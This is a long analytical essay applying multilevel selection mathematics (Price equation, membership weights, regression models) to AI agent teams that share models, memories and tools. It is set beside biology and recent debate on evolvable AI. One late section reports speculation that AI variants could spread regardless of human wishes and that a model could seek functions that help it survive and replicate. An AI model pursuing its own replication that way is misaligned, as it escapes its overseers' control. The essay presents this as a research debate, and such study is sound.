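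The definition of G in Birch's 2019 article, quoted in the blog post *Once more, kin selection and group selection* (2019), uses two concepts from network theory and averages the result over a generation. The clustering coefficient measures how often two contacts of the same individual are in contact with each other. Relative density compares the links inside a group with the links leading out of it. In separate groups of five, every pair of an individual's contacts is linked, so the clustering coefficient is 1. On the grid it is 0, because no two neighbours of the same organism are linked. For the two agent teams, the average over all nineteen agents is 0.97, but the bug agent's own figure is 0.47 because its billing contacts have no links to its search contacts.

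Averaging over time also reduces the effect of temporary overlap. If the bug agent served both teams for one week a year, it would lower G much less than if it served both permanently. Birch suggests reserving the term "group selection" for cases with reasonably stable and well-bounded groups. The billing and search teams would probably qualify if they lasted, but the crosses on the grid would not.

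This makes Godfrey-Smith's "approximation" easier to measure, but G describes the population as a whole. A high G suggests it is reasonable to look for the fitness of the two teams, but it doesn't determine which team should count the bug agent's successors. Very different shared members can also produce the same average. An agent that does half the work of two teams has as many links as one that does almost nothing, unless the links are weighted by the strength of each influence.

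Membership might also come in degrees. Molter, in *Bivalent Selection and Graded Darwinian Individuality*, considers an animal that moves back and forth between two otherwise isolated populations. The philosopher Roberta Millstein treats such an animal as changing populations each time it moves. Molter suggests that if it moves very often and divides its interactions evenly, it may be more accurate to give it a percentage of membership in each population. The percentage could depend on the time it spends in each, the resources it uses there or the offspring it has.

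These measures can disagree. If the bug agent spends half its time on each team, it has 50% membership in both when membership is measured by time. But four of its five successors came from its work for the billing team, so it has 80% membership there and 20% in the search team when membership is measured by successors. Molter's proposal allows either measure, and the choice affects each team's fitness.

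Molter warns against going further and treating the wanderer as partly an individual in one population and partly in the other. Dividing its membership already assumes that there is one individual to divide. The wanderer is a full member of the larger population that contains both smaller ones. Standard population genetics needs whole individuals because it calculates a trait's frequency by dividing the number of individuals with the trait by the total number. Similarly, the company has nineteen agents that it can copy or retire, and the bug agent is one of them even if its effects are spread over two teams. The number of agents is therefore clear, but the teams still have no definite fitness unless there is a reason to prefer one set of percentages.

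### Whether anyone can test for groups

The positions above differ on which patterns of influence make a group, but most assume that researchers can find out who influences whom. The philosopher Bruce Glymour challenges that assumption in *Cross-Unit Causation and the Identity of Groups* (2017). He argues that most theories of group selection require real groups but define a real group in a way that nobody can test.

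To learn whether note-writing affects an agent's success, a researcher compares many agents and usually assumes that each agent's result doesn't depend on how the others behave. That assumption is false if agents affect their teammates. The researcher could compare separate groups instead, but would first need to know where one group ends and another begins, which the test was supposed to establish. The researcher also can't estimate every possible influence, because there are 342 ways for one of nineteen agents to affect another, and one period supplies only nineteen results.

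The operator of an AI system can avoid some of this difficulty by saving the state of all nineteen agents, running the whole system many times from that point, and stopping one agent from writing notes in half of the runs. The operator can then compare runs of the whole system without knowing the groups in advance. This would be expensive, because the operator would have to test each agent in turn, and results vary between runs even when nothing has changed. It also works better on test tasks than on live work, since the operator can't repeat the same interactions with customers. A biologist can sometimes do something similar by growing many populations in separate containers, but rarely with animals in the wild.

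Glymour says that the untestable definitions have alternatives, but that these require or invite nominalism about groups, which many theorists reject. On this view, groups are only labels that researchers place on individuals. Different labels may be useful for different purposes, and no further fact makes one division of the population correct. The example of the nineteen agents seems to support this view, since their successors alone do not determine which team the bug agent belongs to.

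But labels can also affect what happens to AI agents. Suppose the company starts twice as many new instances for the members of whichever team fixes more bugs. An agent's number of successors then depends on the team the company assigns it to, and each member's work affects how many successors its teammates have. The company's rule creates the kind of influence that Godfrey-Smith requires of a group. Managers would still have to decide whether a bug the shared agent fixes counts for billing, search or both, and their decision would change how many successors the other eighteen agents have.

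## How to divide selection among groups that share members

A manager who wants to count the bug-handling agent partly in billing and partly in search needs a version of the Price equation that allows fractional membership. The derivation below is original, but it relies on only one standard theorem of probability. As before, an agent's successors are the new instances it earns through its results.

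### Membership weights in the Price equation

Each agent i has a membership weight m_ik for each team k, which is the share of the agent that belongs to that team. An agent's weights are nonnegative and sum to one. An agent on only one team has a weight of one for that team and zero for every other team.

We can draw a membership at random in two steps. We first pick one of the N agents, each with probability 1/N, and then pick one of that agent's teams, with probabilities equal to the agent's weights. An agent in two teams is no more likely to be picked than an agent in one, because its teams matter only after it has been picked.

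The chance of ending up with team k is n_k/N, where n_k is the sum of all the weights for that team and serves as its size. The team's average fitness W_k and average trait Z_k are averages over its members in which each member counts in proportion to its weight. The law of total covariance holds that the covariance of two quantities across a population equals the covariance of their group averages plus the average covariance inside the groups. Applied to the two-step draw, it gives:

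mean fitness × change in average trait = Cov(W_k, Z_k) + E[Cov_k(w, z)]

This equation has the same form as the standard one, but Cov and E weight each team by n_k/N, and Cov_k weights each member by m_ik. The left side has no membership weights because fitness and trait are properties of the agent, and every agent has the same 1/N chance of selection in the first step. If every agent belongs to only one team, the equation reduces to the standard version for groups of any size.

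Like the simple version, the team-weighted equation assumes exact copying. *Three Paths Through the Levels of Selection* (Krupp, 2024) derives the full equation, which adds a term for the average change in trait from parent to offspring, weighted by the parent's fitness. The effect of retraining a model between periods would appear in that term. The team weights do not alter it, because it compares each agent with its own successors.

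### Three agents in two teams

The smallest useful example has three agents.

| Agent | Trait | Successors | Teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | Team 1 |
| B | 0 | 3 | Teams 1 and 2 |
| C | 0 | 1 | Team 2 |

One of the three agents has the trait, as do two of their six successors, so total selection is 0. Counting B fully in both teams gives four memberships, which raises average fitness from 2 to 9/4 and lowers the average trait from 1/3 to 1/4. The covariance becomes 1/2 − 9/16 = −1/16. A manager would conclude that the trait was declining, although its share had not changed. The error arises because B, which is counted twice, has the most successors and lacks the trait.

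Splitting B equally gives each team a size of 1.5. Team 1 has an average trait of 1/1.5, or 2/3, and an average fitness of (2 + 1.5)/1.5, or 7/3. Team 2 has an average trait of 0 and an average fitness of 5/3. Each team differs by 1/3 from both the mean fitness of 2 and the mean trait of 1/3, so between-team selection is 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9. Within team 1, A has fewer successors than B, which contributes −1/9 and brings the total back to 0.

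| Where B belongs | Between teams | Within teams | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entirely in team 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Half in each | +1/9 | −1/9 | 0 |
| Entirely in team 1 | +1/6 | −1/6 | 0 |

If b is B's share in team 1, between-team selection for the trait is b/(3(1 + b)), which rises steadily from 0 when B is entirely in team 2 to 1/6 when B is entirely in team 1. Selection within teams opposes the trait equally strongly, so the total is zero for every value of b. Overlap therefore doesn't change the total, but the split between the two levels depends on the choice of weights.

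Krupp quotes the theorist Steven Frank on the freedom to choose a partition: "Partitions never change the total effect". Frank considered the choice partly a matter of taste. Krupp objects that choosing between partitions requires knowing how the trait affects fitness.

The bug-handling agent is a larger case that shows how much the choice matters. It spends half its time on billing, but billing accounts for four of its five successors.

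| How the manager divides the bug agent | Share in billing | Between teams | Within teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entirely in search | 0% | +0.29 | 0.00 |
| By time | 50% | +0.35 | −0.06 |
| By source of successors | 80% | +0.39 | −0.09 |
| Entirely in billing | 100% | +0.41 | −0.12 |

The manager can also divide the agent and its output by different rules. Billing might count half of the agent towards its size but four of the five successors towards its output. The total is still correct, because the other team counts the fifth, but between-team selection becomes +0.40 and within-team selection −0.11. Between-team selection favours note-writing under all of these rules, as it did when the agent counted in only one team.

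### Overlapping neighbourhoods of every size

Doekes and Hermsen (2024), in *Multiscale selection in spatially structured populations*, solve a continuous version of the same problem. They study organisms that live in space without separate groups. Around every point they draw a disc of radius r, which they call a local environment. The discs overlap, there are infinitely many of them, and each organism lies in many at once. For any radius, selection in the whole population splits into two parts:

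S = S_local(r) + S_interlocal(r)

S is the covariance between the trait and relative fitness, which is an organism's number of offspring divided by the population average. An organism that survives the period counts as one of its own offspring. S_local is the average selection inside the discs, and S_interlocal is the covariance between the discs' average trait and their average fitness.

The discs' weights prevent double counting. Each organism has one unit of membership, spread evenly over the centres of all the discs that contain it. Adding up the membership at a point gives the local population density, and the disc centred there is weighted by that density, just as the Price equation weights a group by its size. This is the weighted equation above with infinitely many teams and with weights that depend on distance.

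A very small disc contains at most one organism, so all selection is between discs. Once a disc is large enough to hold the whole population, all selection happens within it. Between these extremes, the rate at which S_local changes as r grows measures how much each distance contributes to selection.

Doekes and Hermsen applied the method to a simulation of altruism. Individuals move slowly on a plane, reproduce, die and compete with neighbours for resources. Each has a heritable level of altruism that slows its reproduction and helps its neighbours. Competition reaches four times as far as help. Under these conditions, the individuals form colonies in a regular pattern without any rule that creates groups. Colonies with more altruism are denser and more likely to split in two. Over time, less altruistic mutants take over a colony and it dies out. A neighbouring colony then splits to fill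 the gap.

The population started with no altruism, and the average level of altruism rose. When the researchers shuffled everyone's position at each step, altruism did not evolve. During the first 3,200 generations, selection inside small discs opposed altruism, but selection between discs favoured it more strongly. Selection inside discs favoured altruism only once their radius exceeded about four times the range of help, or roughly half the distance between colonies. Smaller discs usually contain members of only one colony.

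The method also showed that selection against altruism inside the colonies was strongest in discs with a radius of only half the range of help. Wider discs reduced the disadvantage because more altruistic individuals cluster together even within a colony. Treating each colony as one group would have hidden this pattern. Late in the simulation, total selection was close to 0, but local selection still opposed altruism and selection between discs still favoured it. The two forces also cancel in the three-agent example, but only for some placements of B, whereas in the simulation they persist over a range of disc sizes.

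Their second simulation has no lasting groups. A disease spreads among hosts on a grid, following patches of healthy hosts in shifting waves. Strains that spread faster do better within local environments of every size, but they use up the healthy hosts around them, so environments full of them have lower average fitness. Selection favoured faster spread only at distances below five grid points and opposed it at larger distances. The speed of spread levelled off in this structured population, whereas faster strains kept outcompeting slower ones in a population that mixed constantly.

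Doekes and Hermsen show that selection within and between overlapping neighbourhoods can be calculated exactly, which partly answers Godfrey-Smith's demand for a partition. But their disc-shaped neighbourhoods are not competing groups, because a disc leaves no successor discs and the number assigned to it changes with the radius and with the rule for spreading membership. They describe their split as one of several correct options, and consider the group version meaningful only where groups match real clusters of interaction.

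Trying every radius resembles the earlier test of assigning shared members to teams in every reasonable way. But a researcher can measure where organisms are in space, while no comparable measurement determines how much of an agent belongs to each team. Doekes and Hermsen also warn that precise estimates from real populations require large samples, which a company with nineteen agents does not have.

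### Regression on an agent's surroundings

Contextual analysis, the regression that Okasha prefers to the Price equation, has this basic form:

w_i = α + β_1 z_i + β_2 Z_i + e_i

Here w_i is the number of successors of agent i, z_i is its own trait, Z_i is the average trait in its surroundings, α is a baseline and e_i is the part of w_i that the other terms do not explain. The coefficient β_1 measures the effect of the agent's own trait when the surroundings stay the same, and β_2 measures the effect of the surroundings when the agent's own trait stays the same.

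Contextual analysis avoids one error of the Price equation, which gave between-group selection of +0.18 for the earlier trait that affects only its carriers. For that trait, contextual analysis gives β_1 = 2 and β_2 = 0, which correctly shows no group effect.

The regression can also indicate group selection when all groups do equally well. Suppose an operator gives every team exactly ten new instances and divides them among the members according to their results. Good teammates then reduce an agent's share, so β_2 is negative. Goodnight interprets this as group selection that exactly offsets individual selection. Krupp argues that the outcomes are equal because the supply is fixed, and that selection among groups plays no part. A manager can correctly infer from the regression that agents compete with their teammates, but not that some teams are growing at the expense of others.

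Biologists have used contextual analysis on overlapping neighbourhoods in the field. Goodnight describes a 1995 study by Stevens and colleagues of *Impatiens capensis*, a wild flower that grew in a continuous stand. Plants more than 0.25 metres away had little influence on a plant's fitness, so the researchers counted only plants within that distance as its neighbours. Larger plants produced more open flowers regardless of their neighbours. A plant's own size also increased its number of closed, self-pollinating flowers, but the size of its neighbours reduced that number by about as much. Goodnight concludes that overlapping neighbourhoods and separate groups are mathematically no different.

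That is true of the regression itself, but not of the usual next step, which converts the coefficients into amounts of selection. For separate groups, the total is β_1 Var(z) + β_2 Var(Z), where Var is the variance. The exact second term is β_2 Cov(Z, z), where Cov is the covariance. It simplifies to β_2 Var(Z) if each individual's surroundings are the average of one group that includes it, but the two can differ when groups share members.

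In the three-agent example with B split equally, A's surroundings are team 1, whose average trait is 2/3, and C's are team 2, whose average is 0. B's surroundings are halfway between, at 1/3. The regression gives β_1 = −3 and β_2 = 6. With the exact covariance, the agents' own trait contributes −2/3 and their surroundings contribute +2/3, which sum to the correct total of 0. The shortcut gives +4/9 for the surroundings, which makes the total −2/9 instead of 0. A regression with three coefficients always fits three agents perfectly, so these figures illustrate the arithmetic and are not evidence of real effects.

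Here too, the result depends on the weights. If B is entirely in team 1, the two contributions shrink to −2/9 and +2/9. If B is entirely in team 2, each agent's surroundings have the same value as its own trait, so the regression cannot separate the two effects.

Weights that sum to one also assume that an agent in two teams experiences an average of them. This assumption fails for the bug agent, which has five successors, as the sum of its two surroundings predicts, rather than the 2.5 predicted by a 50:50 average. Averaging suits rival membership, but a non-rival member can receive each team's help in full. Weights that count members must still sum to one to keep the total correct, but this isn't required of weights that describe influence.

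### Estimating the effect of each team

Statisticians developed a related regression for pupils with several teachers and patients with several nurses. Browne, Goldstein and Rasbash (2001), in *Multiple membership multiple classification (MMMC) models*, set out a general framework for such data. In its simplest form, with agents and teams in place of pupils and teachers, the model is:

y_i = β_0 + β_1 x_i + Σ_k m_ik u_k + e_i

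The outcome y_i could be an agent's number of successors, and x_i is something already known about the agent, such as its computing budget. Team k has effect u_k on its members, and the sum combines these effects in proportion to the agent's weights. The model treats the team effects as draws from a normal distribution with mean 0. The estimated variance of that distribution shows how much teams matter compared with differences among agents.

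In one application, Browne and colleagues studied salmonella in Danish chickens. Each flock lived in one house on one farm but came from a mixture of parent flocks. Records gave the exact proportion from each parent flock, so the researchers used those proportions as weights and did not have to invent any. Parent flocks and farms accounted for similar amounts of the variation in infection, and houses within a farm accounted for less.

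Other uses depend more on judgement. Leckie (2019), in *Multiple membership multilevel models*, gives the example of a student who has two lessons a week with one teacher and three with another, so the teachers get weights of 0.4 and 0.6. Similarly, *Latent Moment Models for Recurrent Binary Outcomes* (2026) weights hospital units by the proportion of time a patient was exposed to each. An analyst can also use equal weights without noticing, because the package in *Advanced Bayesian Multilevel Modeling with the R Package brms* (2017) applies them to all of a member's groups unless the user supplies other values. Leckie suggests trying several sets of weights to see whether the results change.

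Assigning each member to only one group is worse than using imperfect weights in at least one respect, because it can make groups seem to matter less than they do. *Multiple Membership Multilevel Models* (Centre for Multilevel Modelling, 2013) describes an analyst who assigns every student to the first teacher who taught them. The analysis will probably underestimate how much teachers matter and overestimate how much students differ. Similarly, a company that credits shared agents only to their first team could mistake the effects of its teams for differences among agents.

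As with contextual analysis, the result is not a team's fitness, because a team of weak agents could help its members greatly and still leave few successors. The estimated effect can also mislead if the manager has put the best agents in a favoured team, because it attributes their ability to the team unless x_i accounts for it.

### Members whose effects the data cannot separate

The same kind of regression can estimate what members contribute to their teams. The outcome is each team's result, and the weights describe how much the team uses each member. Some patterns of shared membership make these contributions impossible to estimate, whatever the weights.

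*Structure induced by a multiple membership transformation on the Conditional Autoregressive model* (Gramatica, Liverani and Congdon, 2022) gives the general conditions for estimating the effects of areas from data on doctors' practices. It uses diabetes figures from practices in South London, each of which drew patients from several areas, to estimate risk by area. The data can determine the areas' effects only if there are at least as many practices as areas and the table of weights has full rank, meaning that no area's column of weights is a combination of the others. For AI teams, the teams correspond to the practices and their members to the areas.

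Two members who always serve together fail the second condition. Suppose every team that uses a certain reviewer also uses a certain code runner, to the same extent, and these teams fix four more bugs than the rest. The reviewer might account for three of the bugs and the code runner for one, or the reverse, and every team's result would be the same. Browne and colleagues describe the same problem in schools where each teacher has only one class, so no analysis can separate the teacher's effect from the class's. The company has to run some teams with only one of the two members, because more months of the same pairings won't separate their effects.

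Statistical software may still print separate estimates. If the model starts with the same assumptions about both members, it will assign each an equal share of their joint effect. The equal split looks like a finding, but it comes entirely from those assumptions.

A member present in every team creates a different difficulty, because selection among teams has no difference to act on, however useful that member is. The same is true of a model that makes up the same share of every team. Suppose two teams of ten would leave 42 and 18 successors without a shared test server, and the server adds ten to each. The totals rise to 52 and 28, but the difference is still 24. A regression cannot separate the server's contribution from the baseline β_0. The between-team term of the Price equation is also 0 for the server, because every team uses it.

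The server can still change selection on other traits. It reduces the first team's share of all successors from 70% to 65%, so whatever made that team successful spreads more slowly. Selection among teams could act on the server's use if some teams used it more than others. The operator could also compare the server with rival servers and keep the best, but that would be selection among servers. Replacing the server everywhere on the same day would give weaker evidence, because anything else that changed that day would affect the comparison.

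### Firms with human and AI members

*From Firms to Computation* (Harré, 2025) uses the Price equation to describe organisations that employ both people and AI agents. The trait is performance, such as the quality or speed of work. The paper defines fitness as influence over the organisation's future rather than as a direct count of successors. For people, this influence includes promotion and budgets. For AI agents, it includes how often the organisation deploys them, how much computing power they receive and how often developers update them.

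The first version of the equation has the usual terms for selection between and within groups. A second version divides the within-group part into selection among humans, selection among AI agents, and two terms that link the fitness of one type to the performance of the other. Harré's framework nests employees in teams, teams in divisions and divisions in firms, and the equation gives every group equal weight. Harré notes that several systems can incorporate the same successful AI component at once. If each firm runs its own copy, the equation still applies unchanged, but a single agent that serves two firms belongs to both, so the groups are no longer nested.

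In the three-agent example, suppose A and C are people at different firms and B is an AI agent that works for both. If each firm counts B fully, the first version of Harré's equation gives +1/16 between firms and −1/8 within them, for an incorrect total of −1/16. Membership weights correct this, provided that each firm is also weighted in proportion to the sum of its members' weights.

The second version has a further problem that does not depend on overlap. Each firm in the example has one person and one AI agent, so neither type varies inside a firm, and all four terms for selection within firms are 0. But B is fitter than A and performs worse, which is a real difference inside the first firm. A correct split weights the human and AI terms by each type's share of the firm and adds a term for the gap between the types:

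s(1 − s) × (difference in average fitness) × (difference in average performance)

Here s is the human share of the firm. With B split equally, the first firm is two-thirds human, and the term is 2/9 × (−1) × 1 = −2/9. The firm makes up half the total membership, so its contribution is −1/9, which matches the within-team figure in the earlier table.

Harré's two linking terms instead measure whether people with more influence tend to work with better AI agents, and whether widely used AI agents tend to work with better-performing people. Each term weights each pair of person and AI agent by how much they interact. If all pairs in a firm interact equally, both terms are 0, because the differences from the average cancel out. The terms could help a firm study how it matches people with AI, but adding them to the Price equation generally makes the total wrong.

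Among Harré's measures of fitness, computing power is easy to divide between two firms that share an agent, but an update that improves the agent for both has no natural split, because one firm's benefit doesn't reduce the other's.

Using performance as the trait causes a deeper problem, because the same agent may do well at one firm and badly at the other. The weighted equation keeps total selection fixed as the weights change only if an agent's trait is the same in every team. Suppose B's performance is 1 at the first firm and 0 at the second. B's average performance and the average for all three workers then depend on B's weights. Total selection is 0 if B belongs entirely to the second firm and +1/3 if it belongs entirely to the first. To keep the total independent of the weights, an analyst would have to use a trait that is the same for B at both firms, such as its model version or whether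 it writes notes.

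## Whether teams that share members can be separate units of selection

Membership weights are needed only when a team's fitness is calculated from its members' successors. Second-kind selection does not need them because it counts successor teams. A successor team is a new team that an operator starts from an existing team's configuration, which is the record of its models, tools, instructions and division of work.

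### Counting successor teams

Suppose a company runs four billing teams and four search teams, all using the same model. Each billing team pairs a writer with a reviewer, while each search team has two writers. The next month, based on the teams' results, the company starts eight teams from the billing configuration and four from the search configuration. Billing teams therefore have an average fitness of 2 and search teams an average fitness of 1, which accounts for all 12 new teams. The same model runs in all 12, but calculating fitness doesn't require dividing it between billing and search, because each new team has one parent.

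This count works even when two teams have the same members. *Defining and classifying models of groups* (2025) describes groups whose norms and institutions do not follow directly from the states of their members, and studies them using group-level fitness. For example, the same ten agents might form two teams, only one of which has a rule against releasing unreviewed code. If the company copies the configuration of the team with the rule more often, the rule spreads, even though the two teams have identical membership.

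Changes to a shared model still affect every team that uses it. If an update halves every team's number of successors, billing and search leave four and two new teams instead of eight and four, and billing's share stays at 67%. But if the company has a 10% chance of losing the model, it has a 10% chance of losing both configurations at once. If each configuration had its own model, and each model had an independent 10% chance of being lost, the chance of losing both would be 1%. Each configuration's expected number of successors is the same in both cases, so fitness alone does not show the difference in risk.

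When teams' fates are correlated, evidence also looks stronger than it is. Suppose three configurations that use one model double in number, while three that use another stay level. A manager might see six separate results, but a single difference between the two models could explain them all.

The boundary of a team can also be unclear. If all the billing teams use one memory and one code runner, a new billing team could count as a successor or as growth of a single large team, much as a new aspen trunk on old roots could count as a new tree or as part of the old one. The four billing teams have eight successors and a fitness of 2 if they are counted separately. If they are instead counted as one large team that continues into the next month, that team has one successor and a fitness of 1, the same as the search teams.

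### Teams that keep their resources to themselves

In *The emergence of group fitness*, Clejan, Congleton and Lerch (2022) looked for conditions under which a group has a well-defined fitness. They used evolutionary game theory, which studies how types spread when their success depends on what others do. In these models, a rare new type "invades" a population of residents, and its fitness should predict whether it spreads.

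Clejan and colleagues found two conditions that together are sufficient for what they call entanglement, in which the outcomes of the invading individuals depend on one another so closely that the group has a fitness but no individual has one of its own. The first is that different parts of the group help one another grow through resources whose supply depends on the number of producers, not on the number of recipients. The second is that invading groups do not share these resources with resident groups. The parts can even belong to different species, which suggests that the result could apply to teams that combine different models and tools.

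Two hypothetical teams illustrate the conditions. Every instance runs for one month. In the established team, each reviewer's notes earn enough for the company to start four writers the next month, and each writer's code earns enough to start one reviewer. In the rival team, each reviewer funds three writers and each writer funds three reviewers. The number of new writers depends on the number of reviewers, so writers have no growth rate of their own. Over two months, the established team grows by a factor of 4 × 1 = 4 and the rival by 3 × 3 = 9, so the rival grows faster even though each of its reviewers funds fewer writers.

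Now suppose the teams pool their resources, so that every writer in either team gets an equal share of the benefit from all the notes, and every reviewer an equal share of the benefit from all the code. If each team starts with ten writers and ten reviewers, the totals are:

| | Established team | Rival team |
|---|---|---|
| Instances at the start | 20 | 20 |
| After two months with separate resources | 80 | 180 |
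| After two months with pooled resources | 140 | 140 |

Pooling removes the rival's advantage, and the teams stay equal for as long as it continues. After two months, the company has slightly more instances with pooling than with separate resources, 280 compared with 260. After six months it has fewer, 13,720 compared with 15,860, because the better team has largely taken over when resources are separate.

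Clejan and colleagues describe group fitness as irreducible to the fitness of the group's parts. In the example, group fitness still depends on what the parts do, because the team's growth rate comes from how many writers each reviewer supports and how many reviewers each writer supports. Once the proportions settle, writers and reviewers also grow at the same rate as their team. The example is therefore compatible with Bourrat's view that a group's long-run fitness cannot be independent of its members' fitness.

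A shared AI component breaks the second condition if it passes benefits produced by one team to another. Fixed weights do not, because nothing a team does changes the weights its rival uses. A shared memory does if a newcomer's notes help the established team. GitHub lets agents use stored facts only in the same repository, which keeps the benefits separate for teams in different repositories but not for teams that share one.

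A code runner that serves both teams without changing is like fixed weights, except that the teams can end up competing for it when there is a queue. But if one team repairs the code runner, its rival benefits too. Retraining on everyone's feedback likewise shares the benefits of one team's feedback with the other at each update. An operator who wanted to compare the teams could give each its own memory and postpone updates until the comparison was over.

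The two conditions are sufficient but may not be necessary. Teams that share a memory might still have a well-defined fitness for some other reason, particularly if the benefits that pass between them are small.

### Leaving one team and staying in another

A team may have its own fitness even if some of its members would do just as well elsewhere. *Group and individual selection during evolutionary transitions in individuality* (Shelton and Michod, 2020) measures this with counterfactual fitness, the fitness a group member would have if it lived alone.

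The idea comes from work on volvocine algae, which include single-celled species, small colonies and the larger *Volvox*. A single cell grows to several times its size and then divides several times in quick succession. If the daughter cells stick together for a while, they form a colony, so a small change to the cell's life cycle can produce a group. All the cells in a colony come from one cell, and the model treats them as identical, so it includes no selection within colonies.

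The trait in the model is how much a cell invests in growth. A cell that invests more grows faster but is also more likely to die, so a solitary cell does best with an intermediate amount. Cells in larger colonies are less likely to die, which can change the best amount. A cell that is well adapted to a colony may then do badly alone.

If living in a group makes no difference to how well its members do, the group is a pseudo-group, like a herd of deer that does well only because each deer is fast. Shelton and Michod assume that, apart from chance and genetic linkage, only selection among groups can make cells less fit for life alone. A colony whose cells thrive together but would leave no offspring alone has therefore gone a long way towards becoming an individual.

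Michod describes this change as a "decoupling" of the group's fitness from that of its cells. *Tradeoff breaking as a model of evolutionary transitions in individuality* traces the idea to 2003 and argues that the metaphor has limits. In the paper's model, group fitness and cell fitness cannot diverge if both are measured over the same period. Counterfactual fitness can avoid this objection because it compares a cell in a colony with the same cell alone, rather than with the colony.

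When an agent belongs to several teams, the operator needs to know what happens if the agent leaves one team and stays in the others. Comparing it with an agent living alone doesn't show this. The bug-handling agent from the earlier example has five successors, and the figures below show three ways its two memberships might interact.

| How the memberships interact | Successors if it leaves search | Successors if it leaves billing | Sum of the two losses |
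|---|---|---|---|
| They are independent | 4 | 1 | 1 + 4 = 5 |
| Search work teaches it things that help in billing | 3 | 1 | 2 + 4 = 6 |
| The teams compete for its time | 5 | 3 | 0 + 2 = 2 |

The losses add up to the agent's five successors, and give natural membership weights of 80% and 20%, only when the memberships are independent. If one membership supports the other, the losses count the same successor twice. If the teams compete for the agent's time, leaving one lets it do more for the other, so the losses are too small. The operator also has to specify whether the agent's old team gets a replacement, since that could change the results of everyone the agent still works with.

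A team and a member it shares with other teams can depend on each other to very different degrees. If a code runner serves fifty teams equally and one stops calling it, the code runner might lose only 2% of its work, but that team could no longer test its code. From the code runner's side, the team is close to a pseudo-group.

Shelton and Michod's assumption about the origin of dependence does not carry over to AI. A company can build a reviewer that is useless without a writer before it selects any teams. To show that selection among teams caused the dependence, the company would have to save early versions of the reviewer, select whole teams for several periods, and test whether later versions do worse on their own than earlier ones.

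### Parts that outlive their teams

When single cells evolved into many-celled organisms, they gave up much of their independence, and their reproduction came to depend on that of the whole body. *Autogenic transitions in individuality* (Rainey, 2026) defines such a transition as independent entities becoming components of a new unit "whose parts share a reproductive fate". Rainey considers whether humans and AI could form such a unit, but the same standard applies to a model in a team.

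Rainey describes current language models as having "persistence without descent". Developers retrain and update them, so improvements accumulate, but the models do not reproduce independently. Rainey counts such systems as scaffolds, which change the conditions under which others evolve without being part of what evolves. Even if people could have children only when paired with a certain AI system, the humans would remain the Darwinian component, and the pair would be a full evolutionary individual only if it reproduced as a pair.

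A model that a provider runs for many companies fits this description. If one company discards a team that includes the model, the model keeps running, and if the company copies the team, the copy calls the same model. The model's future therefore hardly depends on the team that relies on it.

Something can outlive a team and still be part of it, just as genes outlive the bodies they are part of. What matters is how they reach the next generation. Most animal genes do so only when the animal carrying them reproduces. In Rainey's example of a transmissible cancer, by contrast, a tumour that began in one dog now passes between dogs as its own lineage, so its survival does not depend on whether any particular dog has puppies.

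Depending on the team's configuration, a model can be a scaffold or share the team's reproductive fate. Some configurations contain only an instruction to call the provider's latest version. New teams inherit the instruction, and selection among teams can favour instructions that lead to good models, but the model itself is a scaffold. In other configurations, the team keeps its own copy of the weights, trains that copy on the team's work and passes the result only to its successors. The copy then shares the team's reproductive fate, because it disappears if the operator discards the team and all its successors. This is true even if other teams started from the same weights.

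A shared memory can change from a part to a scaffold, or the reverse. It behaves like a part when the operator copies it into each new team, and like a scaffold when old and new teams all write to a single copy. If the operator always started, copied and deleted the billing and search teams together, along with their common memory, the unit of selection would be the pair of teams.

### Ready-made parts

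The biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels expect AI lineages to exchange parts much more freely than animals do. *Evolvable AI* (PNAS, April 2026), their paper, is about AI systems that can evolve through copying, variation and selection. Humans choose which variants to copy in a breeder scenario, while in an ecosystem scenario variants spread because they are good at spreading, whether or not anybody wants them.

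The Brighter Side of News' *Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution* lists several ways Müller and colleagues expect AI to acquire ready-made improvements. A developer can attach an adapter, a small add-on that changes a model's behaviour, or merge the weights of two models. A model can also search public code for a function it lacks. Müller and colleagues compare this with bacteria that take up resistance genes from unrelated bacteria. According to Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* (2026), they also suggest that a language model could predict which functions would help it survive and replicate, and then find code that provides them. HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge* adds that such systems could inherit improvements their predecessors acquired during use.

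For teams, this brings back double counting in a different form. Counting successor teams worked because each new team had one parent. If 4 of the 12 new teams combine billing's reviewer with search's memory, and the company counts each of those four as a successor of both configurations, the total becomes 16. Giving each parent half the credit for a shared successor restores the total of 12, but this is harder to justify than in animals, where each parent contributes about half the genes. If a team takes nine parts from billing and one from search, the company could divide the credit by the number of parts or by each part's estimated contribution to the result, and the two methods might disagree.

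Parts can also spread without helping the teams that contain them. In Tierra, a computer world that the biologist Tom Ray built more than thirty years ago, small programs competed for memory and processing time. Some evolved into parasites that lacked their own copying instructions and used those of nearby hosts. An adapter could also spread through many teams because it is easy to install, even if every team would do better without it. The adapter's spread and the number of successor teams would then be poor guides to each other.

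Müller and colleagues also argue, according to The Brighter Side of News, that teams of agents are starting to function as higher-level units. Open Forum replies that similar changes happen in ordinary evolution and are not yet evidence of a major transition. In *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, Rainey had already distinguished changes in how information is stored and passed on from changes that also create a clearly defined unit of selection. Adapters and merged weights change only how information is stored and passed on. A team becomes a unit of selection only if someone or something also copies it as a whole.

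### Domesticated teams

The philosopher Maarten Boudry replied to Müller and colleagues in a July 2026 PNAS commentary, *Domesticated, not feral*. His argument goes back to an earlier paper with Simon Friederich, the abstract of which appears in Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026). Boudry and Friederich accept that AI meets the minimal definition of natural selection, but hold that evolution becomes less Darwinian the more that intelligent agents direct it. Breeders can select for obedience, so selection need not produce selfishness. A Human Progress article defines domestication as human control over reproduction, and by that standard house cats are only partly domesticated.

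In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry applies this to the Darwin Gödel Machine, which Müller and colleagues consider a step towards the ecosystem scenario. The system picks a coding agent from an archive, has a language model write a new version and tests it on programming tasks. Boudry counts this process as breeding because humans chose the tasks, and success on them largely determines which agents have offspring.

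Domestication makes a team's boundary easier to find, because the breeder's decisions determine it. If a company copies a configuration as a whole, the configuration is a unit of selection, even if its model also works in a thousand other teams. Boudry's *What Does AI Want?* quotes the researcher Eric Drexler, who describes AI systems made of many short-lived models with "no persistent, unified entity". This description counts against treating the running team as a lasting agent with interests of its own. But a company can keep and copy the team's configuration after every instance has stopped, as a farmer can keep seed after the plants have died.

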